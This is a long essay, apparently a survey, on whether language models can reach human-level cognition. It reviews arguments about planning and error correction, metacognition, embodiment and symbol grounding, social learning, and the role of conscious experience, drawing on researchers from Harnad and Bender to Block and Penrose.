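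The record on longer jobs points the same way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on software and research tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. That is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. In February 2026 he gave it up, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, Hamilton's curve can be written

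$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

A constant failure rate means k = 1. Hamilton found k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as h, these values imply success rates of about 0.1% for a constant failure rate, 6% for the agents and 20% for people. So agents do better on long tasks than the compounding argument implies, but their success rate still falls faster than people's. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, since another curve fits slightly better and gives different results for very long tasks. The decline in failure rate implied by k below 1 may also come partly from the mix of tasks, if the long tasks that agents complete are the easy ones.

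Software outside the model can also correct its errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that made over a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake, by asking for several answers at each step and taking a vote. The puzzle has a known solution rule, so the achievement was in carrying out the steps accurately. People designed the voting, which fits the architecture view quite well.

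LeCun's own planner has the same problem. It feeds each predicted state back into the world model to get the next one, so its prediction errors can also accumulate. To limit this, it acts, observes the result and plans again. A language-model agent does much the same when it runs its code and reads the error message.

### Kambhampati's generator and checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the correction has to come from outside the model. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model should suggest plans and separate programs should check them. If a checker finds a fault, a controller sends the model either a simple notice that the plan failed or a list of everything wrong with it, and the model tries again. The system outputs a plan only after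 every checker of hard constraints has approved it. The plan is correct to the extent that the checkers' own model of the problem is correct.

They had two reasons for not trusting the model alone. In Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 problems. When they renamed the puzzle's actions and objects, it solved at most 4%. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, so they concluded that GPT-4 was recalling plans instead of working them out. GPT-4 was also bad at checking its own answers. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, letting it criticise its answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had found by chance.

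With an external checker, performance in Blocks World rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but in the disguised version it reached only about 10%. A checker can reject bad plans, but something else has to produce a good one, so a checker helps less when good plans are rare. If each attempt independently has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of 15 is right is $1-(1-p)^{15}$. That is 79% for p = 0.1 and 3% for p = 0.002.

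These results come from models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length, so the claim that models can't plan at all needs newer evidence. But recent systems still use the division of labour. *LAMP* (2026), a system for writing formal mathematical proofs, has language models plan and write each proof, but accepts it only if the proof checker verifies it. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to planning itself by having a model write both a planning program and a proof that the program works.

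I don't think this shows that matching human cognition requires a checker. Kambhampati and colleagues want guarantees, which people don't offer either. Someone planning a holiday forgets that the museum closes on Mondays, and mathematicians publish proofs with mistakes in them. A checker may be the best way to build a reliable planner even if human planning doesn't depend on one. But when a coding agent succeeds by running tests until they pass, its success isn't evidence that the language model could have succeeded without the tests.

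### Monitoring and control

Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave psychology its standard model of metacognition in 1990. They distinguished an object level, which does the thinking, from a meta level, which holds a simplified model of what the object level is doing. They called the flow of information up to the meta level monitoring, and the flow of instructions back down control. A student learning Spanish vocabulary judges that she doesn't know the word for "spoon" yet (monitoring) and goes over it again (control). Her monitoring fails if she wrongly feels sure of the word and stops, and her control fails if she knows she hasn't learned it but stops anyway.

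A language model that gives accurate confidence figures but never acts on them has monitoring without control, which is only half of metacognition. GPT-4's trouble with graph colouring was a failure of monitoring, so the extra control made its results worse. But the two levels in Nelson and Narens's model are functions, and the model doesn't require separate hardware for them. A single network could draft an answer, assess it and rewrite it, using the context window to carry information between the steps.

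Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), a group of psychologists and AI researchers, argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that AI is especially weak at metacognition. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, such as those with unclear goals or unknown odds. Some strategies, like rules of thumb, work on the problem directly. Metacognitive strategies manage the thinking, like recognizing the limits of one's knowledge or looking for another person's perspective. In one of their examples, an eminent cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, a decision that more medical knowledge would not have prompted. They expect better metacognition to make AI more reliable in new situations and easier to cooperate with. They argue that AI needs this ability and discuss how to train it, but leave open whether it needs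 a dedicated component.

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who trained in computational cognitive neuroscience, suggests that people learn most of this machinery rather than being born with it. In his view, a person understands an idea by actively comparing it with memories and other beliefs and noticing where they clash. The skills for doing this are habits that people rarely write down, so a model trained on text has little chance to learn them. People practise these skills deliberately until they become automatic, then use them to learn other things better. Herd thinks a model might do the same with continual learning, if new training stopped interfering with old abilities.

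If he is right, language models need better planning and self-monitoring, as the architecture view holds, and they could gain both through continual learning, without anyone designing a module for either. But a system that learns from checking its own thoughts must already be able to check them a little, or it will practise its mistakes. Reinforcement learning on tasks with known answers might supply that initial ability, but Herd worries that it needs too much data unless the model directs its own practice, as people do.

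### Hassabis and LeCun at Davos

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also combines the two views. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence and might need one or two more breakthroughs. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that the gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He gave even odds of reaching human-level intelligence within the decade, though not with systems built exactly like today's. His position is weaker than the architecture view, because better planning could come from training.

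LeCun, who had left Meta to found a company that builds world models, said at Davos that language models would never match human cognition. He couldn't imagine a working agent that couldn't predict the consequences of its actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he said much the same in July.

He has since kept his conclusion but changed his reasons. The 2024 slides listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) ("The next generation of AI must understand the real world"), he said that language models excel at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the physical world is much harder to predict. This is a large concession, because the compounding-error argument also applied to mathematics, where one uncorrected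 error should ruin a long proof. His remaining claim is about the physical world, and the relevant evidence there comes from robots with learned world models.

### The Bitter Lesson

Anyone who proposes new machinery has to answer the argument in Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building in what they know about thinking, which helps for a while but eventually loses to general methods that use more computing power. Chess programs that searched deeply beat ones built around human understanding of the game, and the same happened in speech recognition and computer vision. By analogy, general methods would soon outperform a hand-designed planner for language models.

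The objection is strong against Soar's handwritten rules. It is weaker against LeCun's design, because Sutton named learning and search as the two general methods that keep improving with more computing power, and LeCun's planner searches over a model it has learned. People would design the layout of the modules and the intrinsic cost, but they also designed the layout of today's language models. Sutton himself has proposed a common model of an intelligent agent, with components for perception, choosing actions, estimating value and predicting the world, which looks a lot like LeCun's diagram.

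Go is the best example of built-in planning machinery improving a program's performance. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned which moves were good only by playing itself, but engineers wrote the procedure it used to look ahead. DeepMind rated the complete program at 5,185 on the Elo scale and its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, at 3,055, a gap at which the network would almost never win a game against the complete program. But the rules of Go determine exactly what position follows from each move, so AlphaGo Zero never had to plan with a world model that might be wrong, as LeCun's robot would.

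## The view that intelligence needs a body and a social life

LeCun wants machines to learn about the physical world so that they can work in it. Other researchers go further and argue that nothing can think as people do without a body, or without other people. The encyclopedia entry *Embodied Cognition* (Dove, 2021, revised November 2026) describes a research programme whose members agree that the body matters to thought but make many claims about how, some of them incompatible. Some researchers argue that words need a connection to things, or that concepts are partly made of perception and movement. Others argue that abstract thought depends on the skills of moving and sensing, that only a living thing has a reason to make sense of anything, or that thinking begins in interaction between people.

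A body also has to be more than hardware, since every AI runs on a physical machine. *Can minds be disembodied?* (University of Minnesota, 2026), the abstract for a talk by the philosopher Hong Yu Wong, raises this problem. Materialists think every mind needs some physical basis, but it doesn't obviously follow that every mind needs a body.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

If you tried to learn Chinese as your first language using only a dictionary written in Chinese, each definition would lead you to more characters you couldn't read. Harnad (1990) used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to ask how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, when their meaning seems to come only from the people who interpret them. Codebreakers do decipher unknown scripts, but they already know a language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thought adding all of Chinese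 literature to the dictionary wouldn't help.

His solution starts with the senses. A learner stores copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye and uses them to judge how alike two horses look. From these copies, it learns the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has learned "stripes" the same way, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could recognise the first zebra it sees.

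So most words don't need their own connection to the senses. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues later calculated in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016) that about 1% of a dictionary's words are enough to define all the others. If that is roughly right, a little sensory experience could ground a very large vocabulary.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He proposed neural networks as part of the solution because they could learn which features go with which names. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text has no horse shapes to learn from, so the dictionary problem still seems to apply. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) draws this conclusion, describing text as ungrounded in the same way as other symbols.

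Harnad's argument supports less of the embodiment view than people often assume. He set movement aside, assuming it would work much as perception does, so the system he describes needs sensors more than limbs. He also wrote in a footnote that grounding is a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. An engineer who got all the desired performance from ungrounded symbols would have no reason to ask for more, though Harnad suspected that grounding would help with robots and machine vision.

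### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation between forms and what people use them to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the relation that pairs them. One pair might join the words "Open the window!" to the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. A system that learns only to predict text is given the expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation.

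They illustrate this with a story. A and B, two English speakers, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see either island, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

O does well at small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar-sounding things, so O sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that someone who writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O doesn't know what to tell her. GPT-2, a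 language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

Two shorter examples use tasks that require no ingenuity. In one, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does. It must then run a program and give its output. In the other, a model gets English text and photographs, with nothing linking the text to the photographs, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair and say that this is their point, because the training data leaves out what the tests require.

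The bear example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because O has only overheard two people who may never have mentioned bears, while a modern model has read many accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorize infinitely many responses. But even without understanding, O might learn general rules instead of memorizing responses. A child who learns to add can answer sums she has never seen, because a finite set of rules covers them all. The argument therefore depends on how well rules learned from text can track the world the text describes.

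### What the structure of language reveals

People mostly write about the physical world, and its regularities leave patterns in their text. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, describes one such pattern in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), though he uses it to argue that models lack understanding. People know that "The fridge is in the apple" is wrong because fridges are bigger than apples. A system that had never perceived anything could avoid the sentence by following a grammatical rule that allows "the apple" before "is in" and "the fridge" after it, but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every combination. Spiegel suspects that language models work this way, reducing meaning to extremely elaborate syntax.

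Counting the rules makes this less plausible. With 10,000 nouns, there are 100 million ways to fill in "X is in Y". A system could store a separate verdict on each, or it could store one number per noun and allow the sentence when X has a smaller number than Y. The second method would make some mistakes, but it needs far less storage and works for pairs that never occurred in the training text. The numbers would be rough sizes. Spiegel argues that a model trained to predict text will learn whatever predicts it well enough and is easier to learn than a world model, but in this case a crude piece of a world model is easier to learn than the separate verdicts.

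Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives the strongest version of the reply in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, writing that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) accept that the statistics of text reflect meaning, but argue that they reflect only part of it because writing is only part of how people use language.

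Structure alone can't establish what words refer to. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if you know only that some unknown things stand in some unknown relations, any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit that description. O might work out every relation among "coconut", "rope" and "tree" and still have nothing that ties the pattern to coconuts in particular. Bender and Koller are therefore right that he couldn't pick a coconut out from a row of objects.

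But O can observe some of what A and B talk about, because it is on the cable. If A types "send that again" and B repeats the last message, O has seen both the request and what satisfies it. He could learn words for numbers, repetition and order in the same way, then use them to learn others, as Harnad's learner does with zebras. So the claim that form can never teach meaning is too strong, at least for conversation about text and perhaps for much of mathematics, though it is much more convincing for something like the taste of coconut.

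Bender and Koller discuss a harder case for their view, in which programs learn to translate without any examples of translation. The programs are given separate collections of text in two languages and match the patterns in one to the patterns in the other. Bender and Koller grant that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answer that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. This lets them maintain that programs trained only on text don't understand language, but they can no longer predict that such programs will translate less accurately.

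Bender and Koller's argument also doesn't directly apply to many of today's models. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they agree that data linking words to other things could teach some meaning. Developers now also train models on captioned pictures and on code that a computer runs, a step the Java example left out. The argument therefore doesn't show that these models lack understanding, and their success doesn't refute it. It does imply that any learner, human or not, needs a link between words and things to learn meaning, and a body is one way to get that link.

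### Spiegel on adding pictures and actions

Spiegel doesn't expect more kinds of data to be enough. Developers often train separate components for language, vision and action and then join them through a shared code. He argues that this cuts connections that should have been there from the start, since one instruction can correspond to many movements and one picture to many captions. Models trained this way also copy concepts that people have already formed, without learning to form new ones. He wants researchers to "treat embodiment and interaction with the environment as primary". He would use one perception system for images and text, and one action system for writing and handling objects, and let any specialization emerge as the machine interacts with its surroundings.

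Spiegel objects to relying on text because he thinks some problems, such as washing the dishes, can't be turned into problems about symbols. Researchers have found that a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello contains information about the state of the board. Spiegel replies that you can play Othello with pen and paper, and a list of moves fully determines the board, but no description fully determines the physical world.

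Spiegel's conclusion comes partly from his definition of AGI, which includes being able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, by Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, goes further and defines AGI as an ability of a robot, which has to work in both virtual and physical settings, with and without words. A machine that can't move things fails by these standards, but so would a brilliant mechanic who was paralysed. To support the embodiment view, we would need evidence that a system without a body also understands cars or knots less well, or can't guide someone else through the task.

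### Concepts made of perception and action

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that what an animal perceives depends on what it can sense and do, and that its mind doesn't passively build a picture of a world already divided up. Colour was one of their main examples, since people, pigeons and bees have different eyes and sort light into different colours. They called their approach enactive, because the animal's activity helps bring about the world it experiences.

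The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made a narrower proposal in 1999. Most theories had assumed that the brain translates what it perceives into abstract symbols and thinks with those. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes his objection, known as the transduction problem, that it is unclear how this translation would work. Barsalou suggested that thinking about a chair instead partly reactivates the states involved in seeing chairs and sitting on them. On his account, the concept of a chair is the ability to produce these simulations. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* gives the example that someone who knows how a paper sandwich wrapper feels and what it weighs can see that it could also be used as a ball or a hat.

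Some experiments fit this account. Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou found in 2003 that people confirmed that a blender is loud more quickly after confirming that leaves rustle than after confirming that cranberries are tart. Switching from taste to sound seems to take time, even when people are only reading words. But the same delay could occur if the concept of a blender is made of abstract symbols that also trigger some activity in the hearing system. Dove reports that critics often accuse proponents of embodied cognition of mistaking something that causes or accompanies thinking for a part of it.

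Even if Barsalou is right about people, it doesn't follow that every thinker needs the same kind of concepts. A machine might represent the wrapper in some other way and still suggest using it as a hat. A defender of his view could insist that a concept made of other material is a different concept. Anyone who requires the same inner process could then conclude that the machine doesn't match human cognition, but this objection wouldn't identify any task the machine must fail.

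### Brooks, Moravec and the hard part

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought AI research should have started with moving and sensing. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, and language and expert knowledge came quickly after that. He took this as a sign that moving and sensing were most of the problem. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots built in layers, each of which connects sensing directly to action. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. The robots had no central program to model the room or decide what to do, and they ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

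The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the same imbalance. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalls that researchers in the early 1970s connected cameras and robot arms to programs that could reason about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. The observation that adult reasoning is easier for computers than a small child's perception and movement became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution perfected the child's skills over a very long time, so they feel effortless to us and we don't notice how much they involve.

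Researchers' forecasts suggest that the paradox persists. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry better than people by about 2022 and to assemble any Lego set better by about 2025. In the 2024 survey, the forecasts were 2030 and 2031. Junghee Ryu, whose company RLWRLD develops AI for robot hands, told Thorbecke that language models plan well but can't do any job that needs dexterity. He thinks that robots' hands and brains have to develop together. Ryu has a commercial interest in these claims, but few people would dispute the one about language models.

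The other half of Brooks's position, that abstract thought has to be built on movement and perception, has done much worse. If it were right, a machine that can't reliably fold a shirt shouldn't be able to settle a Millennium Prize problem, but AI settled one in 2026, and that result helped change Patel's forecast. One can reply that models learned mathematics from people, who have bodies. That may show that mathematics had to begin with embodied creatures, but not that everyone who learns it later needs a body.

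Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents, because an agent can also act in a real software environment such as an operating system or a database. Today's coding agents act in such environments, see the results and adjust, and they can do real damage. If intelligence requires interaction with an environment where the agent can turn out to be wrong, coding agents have some of that interaction. If the environment must also be physical, someone has to explain which feature of physical objects intelligence requires.

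### Having something at stake

Enactivists have an answer that doesn't depend on hands or eyes. A bacterium swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to keep rebuilding itself and would otherwise die, so the bacterium's needs make some parts of its surroundings good or bad for it. Enactivists call this sense-making and consider it the simplest form of what minds do. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used the idea to define an agent as an individual that sets itself apart from its surroundings, is itself a source of its interactions with them, and acts by norms that come from its own activity, such as the need to stay alive.

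A language model fits this definition badly. Its output doesn't keep it running, and its developers choose its goals. Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and psychologist at the University of Cincinnati, says in the university's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023) that language models "don't give a damn", whereas people do: "Things matter to us. We are committed to our survival." He connects this to the models' tendency to make things up, since they neither know nor care whether what they write is true.

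Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, argues that a science of cognition must study people as embodied, social animals. In the comment's opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprints under the same title, he defines intelligence as the ability to solve complex, demanding problems and says that computers have clearly had it for years. His claim is about how people think, so a machine that outperformed people on every test wouldn't refute it.

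Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, uses the same contrast to explain why people treat chatbots as though someone were there. Throughout human evolution, only living, vulnerable creatures that persisted through time could hold a fluent conversation. Chatbots can do so without being alive, and Macrine argues that people's brains respond to the signs of life in their conversation even when people know better. She offers this as a hypothesis with a testable prediction, that the response will depend on how a system behaves and not on what its users believe about it. Because the prediction is about users, it could be correct even if a machine doesn't need to be alive to think.

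To show that only living things can think, enactivists have to explain why goals supplied from outside aren't enough. LeCun's proposed robot has an intrinsic cost that makes a low battery bad for it. An enactivist would object that only the engineers care about the battery, since the robot doesn't maintain itself. But people didn't choose hunger or fear of death either; evolution supplied them. The remaining difference is that an animal's body breaks down if the animal stops acting, and it isn't obvious why this should make any thinker better at choosing which facts matter in a tax return. It may matter more for whether the animal feels anything, which is a separate question.

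### Shared attention and teaching

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, thought that the higher forms of human thought begin in interactions between people. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and an adult hands it over. After this happens often enough, the baby starts reaching to get the adult's help, and the failed grasp becomes pointing. He thought that reasoning develops in a similar way. An adult talks a child through a problem, the child later talks herself through it aloud, and eventually she does it silently. She can do more with help than alone, and he thought that good teaching focuses on what she can do only with help.

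The American psychologist Michael Tomasello has tried to explain what makes this possible in people and not in other apes. Chimpanzees can follow a gaze and work out what someone is trying to do. Towards the end of their first year, human babies also start to attend to things together with an adult, each aware that the other is attending too. Tomasello argues that this joint attention grows into shared goals, cooperation and teaching. Because children learn faithfully from others, each generation can start from what the last one worked out, and improvements accumulate.

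Bender and Koller argue that children don't learn language just by hearing it. They cite experiments on joint attention, in which toddlers learned words from someone attending to an object with them but not from a speaker behind a screen. They conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. This inference is weaker than their octopus argument. Children may need joint attention because they hear so few words and have to guess quickly what each one refers to, and a machine with thousands of times more text might not need it.

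People have also overstated how much social life can contribute to intelligence. Efimov and colleagues describe a Soviet school for deaf-blind children whose supporters said it proved that teaching could create a mind from nothing. But the four famous pupils had all learned to speak before they became deaf-blind, and each still had some sight or hearing.

Vygotsky and Tomasello were explaining how humans come to think. Applied to AI, the social claim could mean that every thinker must grow up among others, or only that the people it learns from must have done so. Language models already satisfy the second version, since they learn from what generations of people wrote for one another. They are further from satisfying the first. A user and a model can work through a mistake together, but Vygotsky cared most that the child could later do it alone. A model that loses the lesson when its context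 window is cleared hasn't learned to do that. The first version therefore depends on continual learning, because social life can't shape a model that doesn't change lastingly.

Someone can think that intelligence needs a social life without thinking that it needs a body. Agüera y Arcas agrees that much of intelligence is social, and suggests that learning complex sequences and interacting with others may be enough to produce general intelligence. Chemero disagrees. According to the publisher's description of *Intertwined Creatures* (2026), he argues that the mind depends on the body, its surroundings and other people. If Agüera y Arcas is right, a chatbot that remembered everyone it talked to would have most of what it needs for general intelligence.

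## The view that conscious experience does cognitive work

On the consciousness view, a language model that felt nothing would still fall short of a person, even if it had lasting memory, a robot body and plenty of people to talk to, because experience contributes something to human thought that nothing else can fully replace. Whether a machine could feel anything is a separate question. Someone who thinks experience is indispensable may expect computers to have it, and someone who doubts that computers will ever be conscious may still expect them to do everything people do.

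### Phenomenal and access consciousness

People use the word "consciousness" for several things, and Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated two of them. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to have a headache or hear a trumpet. Block didn't think anyone could define it without going in a circle, so he pointed to examples. He defined access consciousness by its use. A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for rational control of what one does and says. (He didn't strictly require speech, because he wanted to count chimpanzees.)

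Experience and access normally occur together. A burn hurts, and you know about the pain, so you can mention it or look for cold water. But Block thought one could occur without the other. For example, you might be deep in conversation and realize at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. In his view, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

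He drew the distinction to expose a mistake about blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess, though, they can often tell whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They don't use this information unprompted. In a much-repeated example, a thirsty patient doesn't reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Several writers had concluded from this that consciousness has the function of making information available for reasoning and action.

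Block objected that these patients lack both kinds of consciousness, access and experience. The lack of access is enough to explain why the patient doesn't reach for the glass, since access means that information is available for that sort of use. The lack of experience might explain the lack of access, but blindsight alone doesn't show that it does. Block also imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the thought that there is an X on his left simply comes to him, although he sees nothing there. He would have access without experience. Nobody seems to be like this, which is some evidence that experience matters, and Block called the reasoning he was criticizing "substantially confused but also substantially right".

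The dispute over AI is about phenomenal consciousness because access consciousness is much easier to build. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, writes that most recent AI systems trivially have something like access consciousness, since the results of some computations feed into others. Block's standard is stricter because it requires rational control, but a fact in a model's context window is at least available for its reasoning and answers. If models needed better access, engineers could treat that as a problem of information flow, and the consciousness view would become part of the architecture view.

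Mudrik and several co-authors (2025) reject Block's division. They propose that consciousness requires both phenomenal content and access, and that neither is a kind of consciousness by itself. If they are right, the superblindsight patient isn't conscious of the X in any sense.

*Is Phenomenal Consciousness Necessary for AGI?* (2026), a review of the debate, contrasts dissociation, the view that experience and human-level intelligence are separable, with association, the view that intelligence needs experience. Supporters of association explain this need in two ways. Functionalists identify experience with some function that intelligence requires, such as broadcasting information across the brain. Others think experience is itself part of some aspect of intelligence, such as understanding what words mean or acting out of concern for oneself. Only the second explanation suggests that engineers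 could copy every function and still leave something out.

### Feelings as motives

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from a reward that its programmers defined. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) argue in *Consciousness matters* that such a reward has no value for the program itself, whereas people do things because of how those things feel. Enactivists also say that nothing matters to a machine, but they think things matter to a being because it has to stay alive, rather than because it has experiences.

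Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry compare being fed by a drip with eating an unpalatable hospital meal. Both supply nutrients, but the meal has a further value that exists only because someone experiences it. The two kinds of value can conflict, as when a BASE jumper seeks the thrill of a dangerous fall. They suggest that experience may act as a mental currency that lets a person compare things as different as a glass of wine and a friend's company.

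Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry use a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert to show how much people value experience. You are offered a large reward to become a zombie, which in philosophy means a being that functions just as you do but feels nothing. Most people would refuse. But the offer only makes sense if you could behave the same way without experience, which Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry need to deny. Even if experience were the most valuable thing in your life, it might have no effect on what you do.

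A common currency doesn't obviously require feeling either. Most models of decision-making represent the value of each option as a number, and a program can use such numbers to accept a small loss now for a bigger gain later. Rats do something similar when they put up with cold to get tastier food. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) uses the rats to illustrate how feelings make behaviour flexible, but the rats' behaviour alone doesn't show that a creature needs feelings to make such a trade.

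Moncoucy and colleagues argue mainly that feelings give an animal information it can't calculate, which is how a situation will affect its chances of leaving descendants. Thirst gives it a rough indication, because the unpleasantness signals that its present state is bad and pushes it to find water. Once animals have feelings, they can pursue pleasant ones for their own sake, as people do when they binge-watch television. Moncoucy and colleagues cite pain asymbolia, a condition in which people can feel where they are injured but don't mind, and may do nothing to protect themselves. This is good evidence that detecting damage isn't enough to motivate someone, but it doesn't show whether the missing motive was the unpleasant feeling or the brain process that normally accompanies it, since the patients have lost both. Block's objection about blindsight applies here too.

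Moncoucy and colleagues grant that a system without experience could in principle do everything they describe, but they regard this as either pure speculation or something that would require a different evolutionary history from ours. AI systems do have a different history, because engineers built them. Even if feelings were evolution's only route to flexible behaviour on Earth, engineers might have found another.

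### Experience and meaning

In *No Qualia?*, Masi (2024) argues that AI can't achieve general intelligence without conscious experience, because nothing else can give symbols a meaning. He begins with John Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room following English instructions for answering Chinese messages. His replies might convince people outside that he was fluent, but he would understand none of the conversation.

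The embodiment view suggests connecting the symbols to the world through cameras and hands. Masi thinks this would help but wouldn't be enough. Some philosophers have argued that human feedback already connects a language model's words to real things. Masi replies that this only moves the problem to the people giving the feedback, since someone still has to explain how networks of neurons come to mean anything. He argues that meaning depends on experience, so a machine needs experience to understand what its words are about.

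Saying that a pattern of neurons comes with an experience also doesn't explain how the pattern can be about coconuts. The taste of coconut may well be part of what a person means by the word, but it is harder to name an experience that gives "prime number" its meaning.

Masi also cites failures that he takes as signs of missing understanding. Language models did worse at school mathematics when researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the question, and some couldn't reliably count words. These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and such failures have many possible causes. But his conclusion doesn't rest only on them, because he defines general intelligence as reasoning based on "semantic awareness". By that definition, a machine with no conscious experience could outperform people on every test and still not be AGI. So his argument is about whether a machine could have the same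 inner process as a person, and it gives little reason to expect such a machine to score lower.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians use conscious understanding to see the truth of statements that no computer following a fixed program could establish.

He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let F be a system of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check. Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement, $G_F$, that in effect states that F can't prove $G_F$. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove $G_F$. Since this is what $G_F$ states, $G_F$ is true.

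Suppose that a program captures everything a mathematician could ever establish about arithmetic, and that F is the corresponding system. Penrose argues that she can see that F is sound, because it contains only her own methods of reasoning. She can therefore see that $G_F$ is true. F can't prove $G_F$, so the program didn't capture everything she could establish. The same argument applies to any other program, so Penrose concludes that her understanding isn't a computation.

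The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument, is that the mathematician has established less than this. Write Con(F) for the statement that F is consistent. What she can prove is

$$\mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G_F$$

F can prove this too. F can't prove Con(F), but it isn't clear that she can either. A system that captured all her mathematical abilities would be enormously complicated, and she might not recognize it as a description of herself, let alone check that it was free of contradictions. The system might not even be consistent, since people make mistakes. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. The theorem doesn't rule out that people are machines that can't prove their own reasoning is consistent.

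Penrose offered a more careful version of his argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), in which mathematicians correct their slips and rely only on what they find unassailable. David Chalmers, a philosopher who doesn't think physics explains consciousness, objected to the assumption that a reasoner can know her own reasoning to be sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a computer. Penrose's argument therefore fails regardless of AI's recent proofs, which don't decide the issue because any result that a proof checker accepts is a theorem of a fixed system.

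Even if he were right, he would still have to connect uncomputable thinking with experience. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that both come from quantum events inside neurons, governed by undiscovered physical laws.

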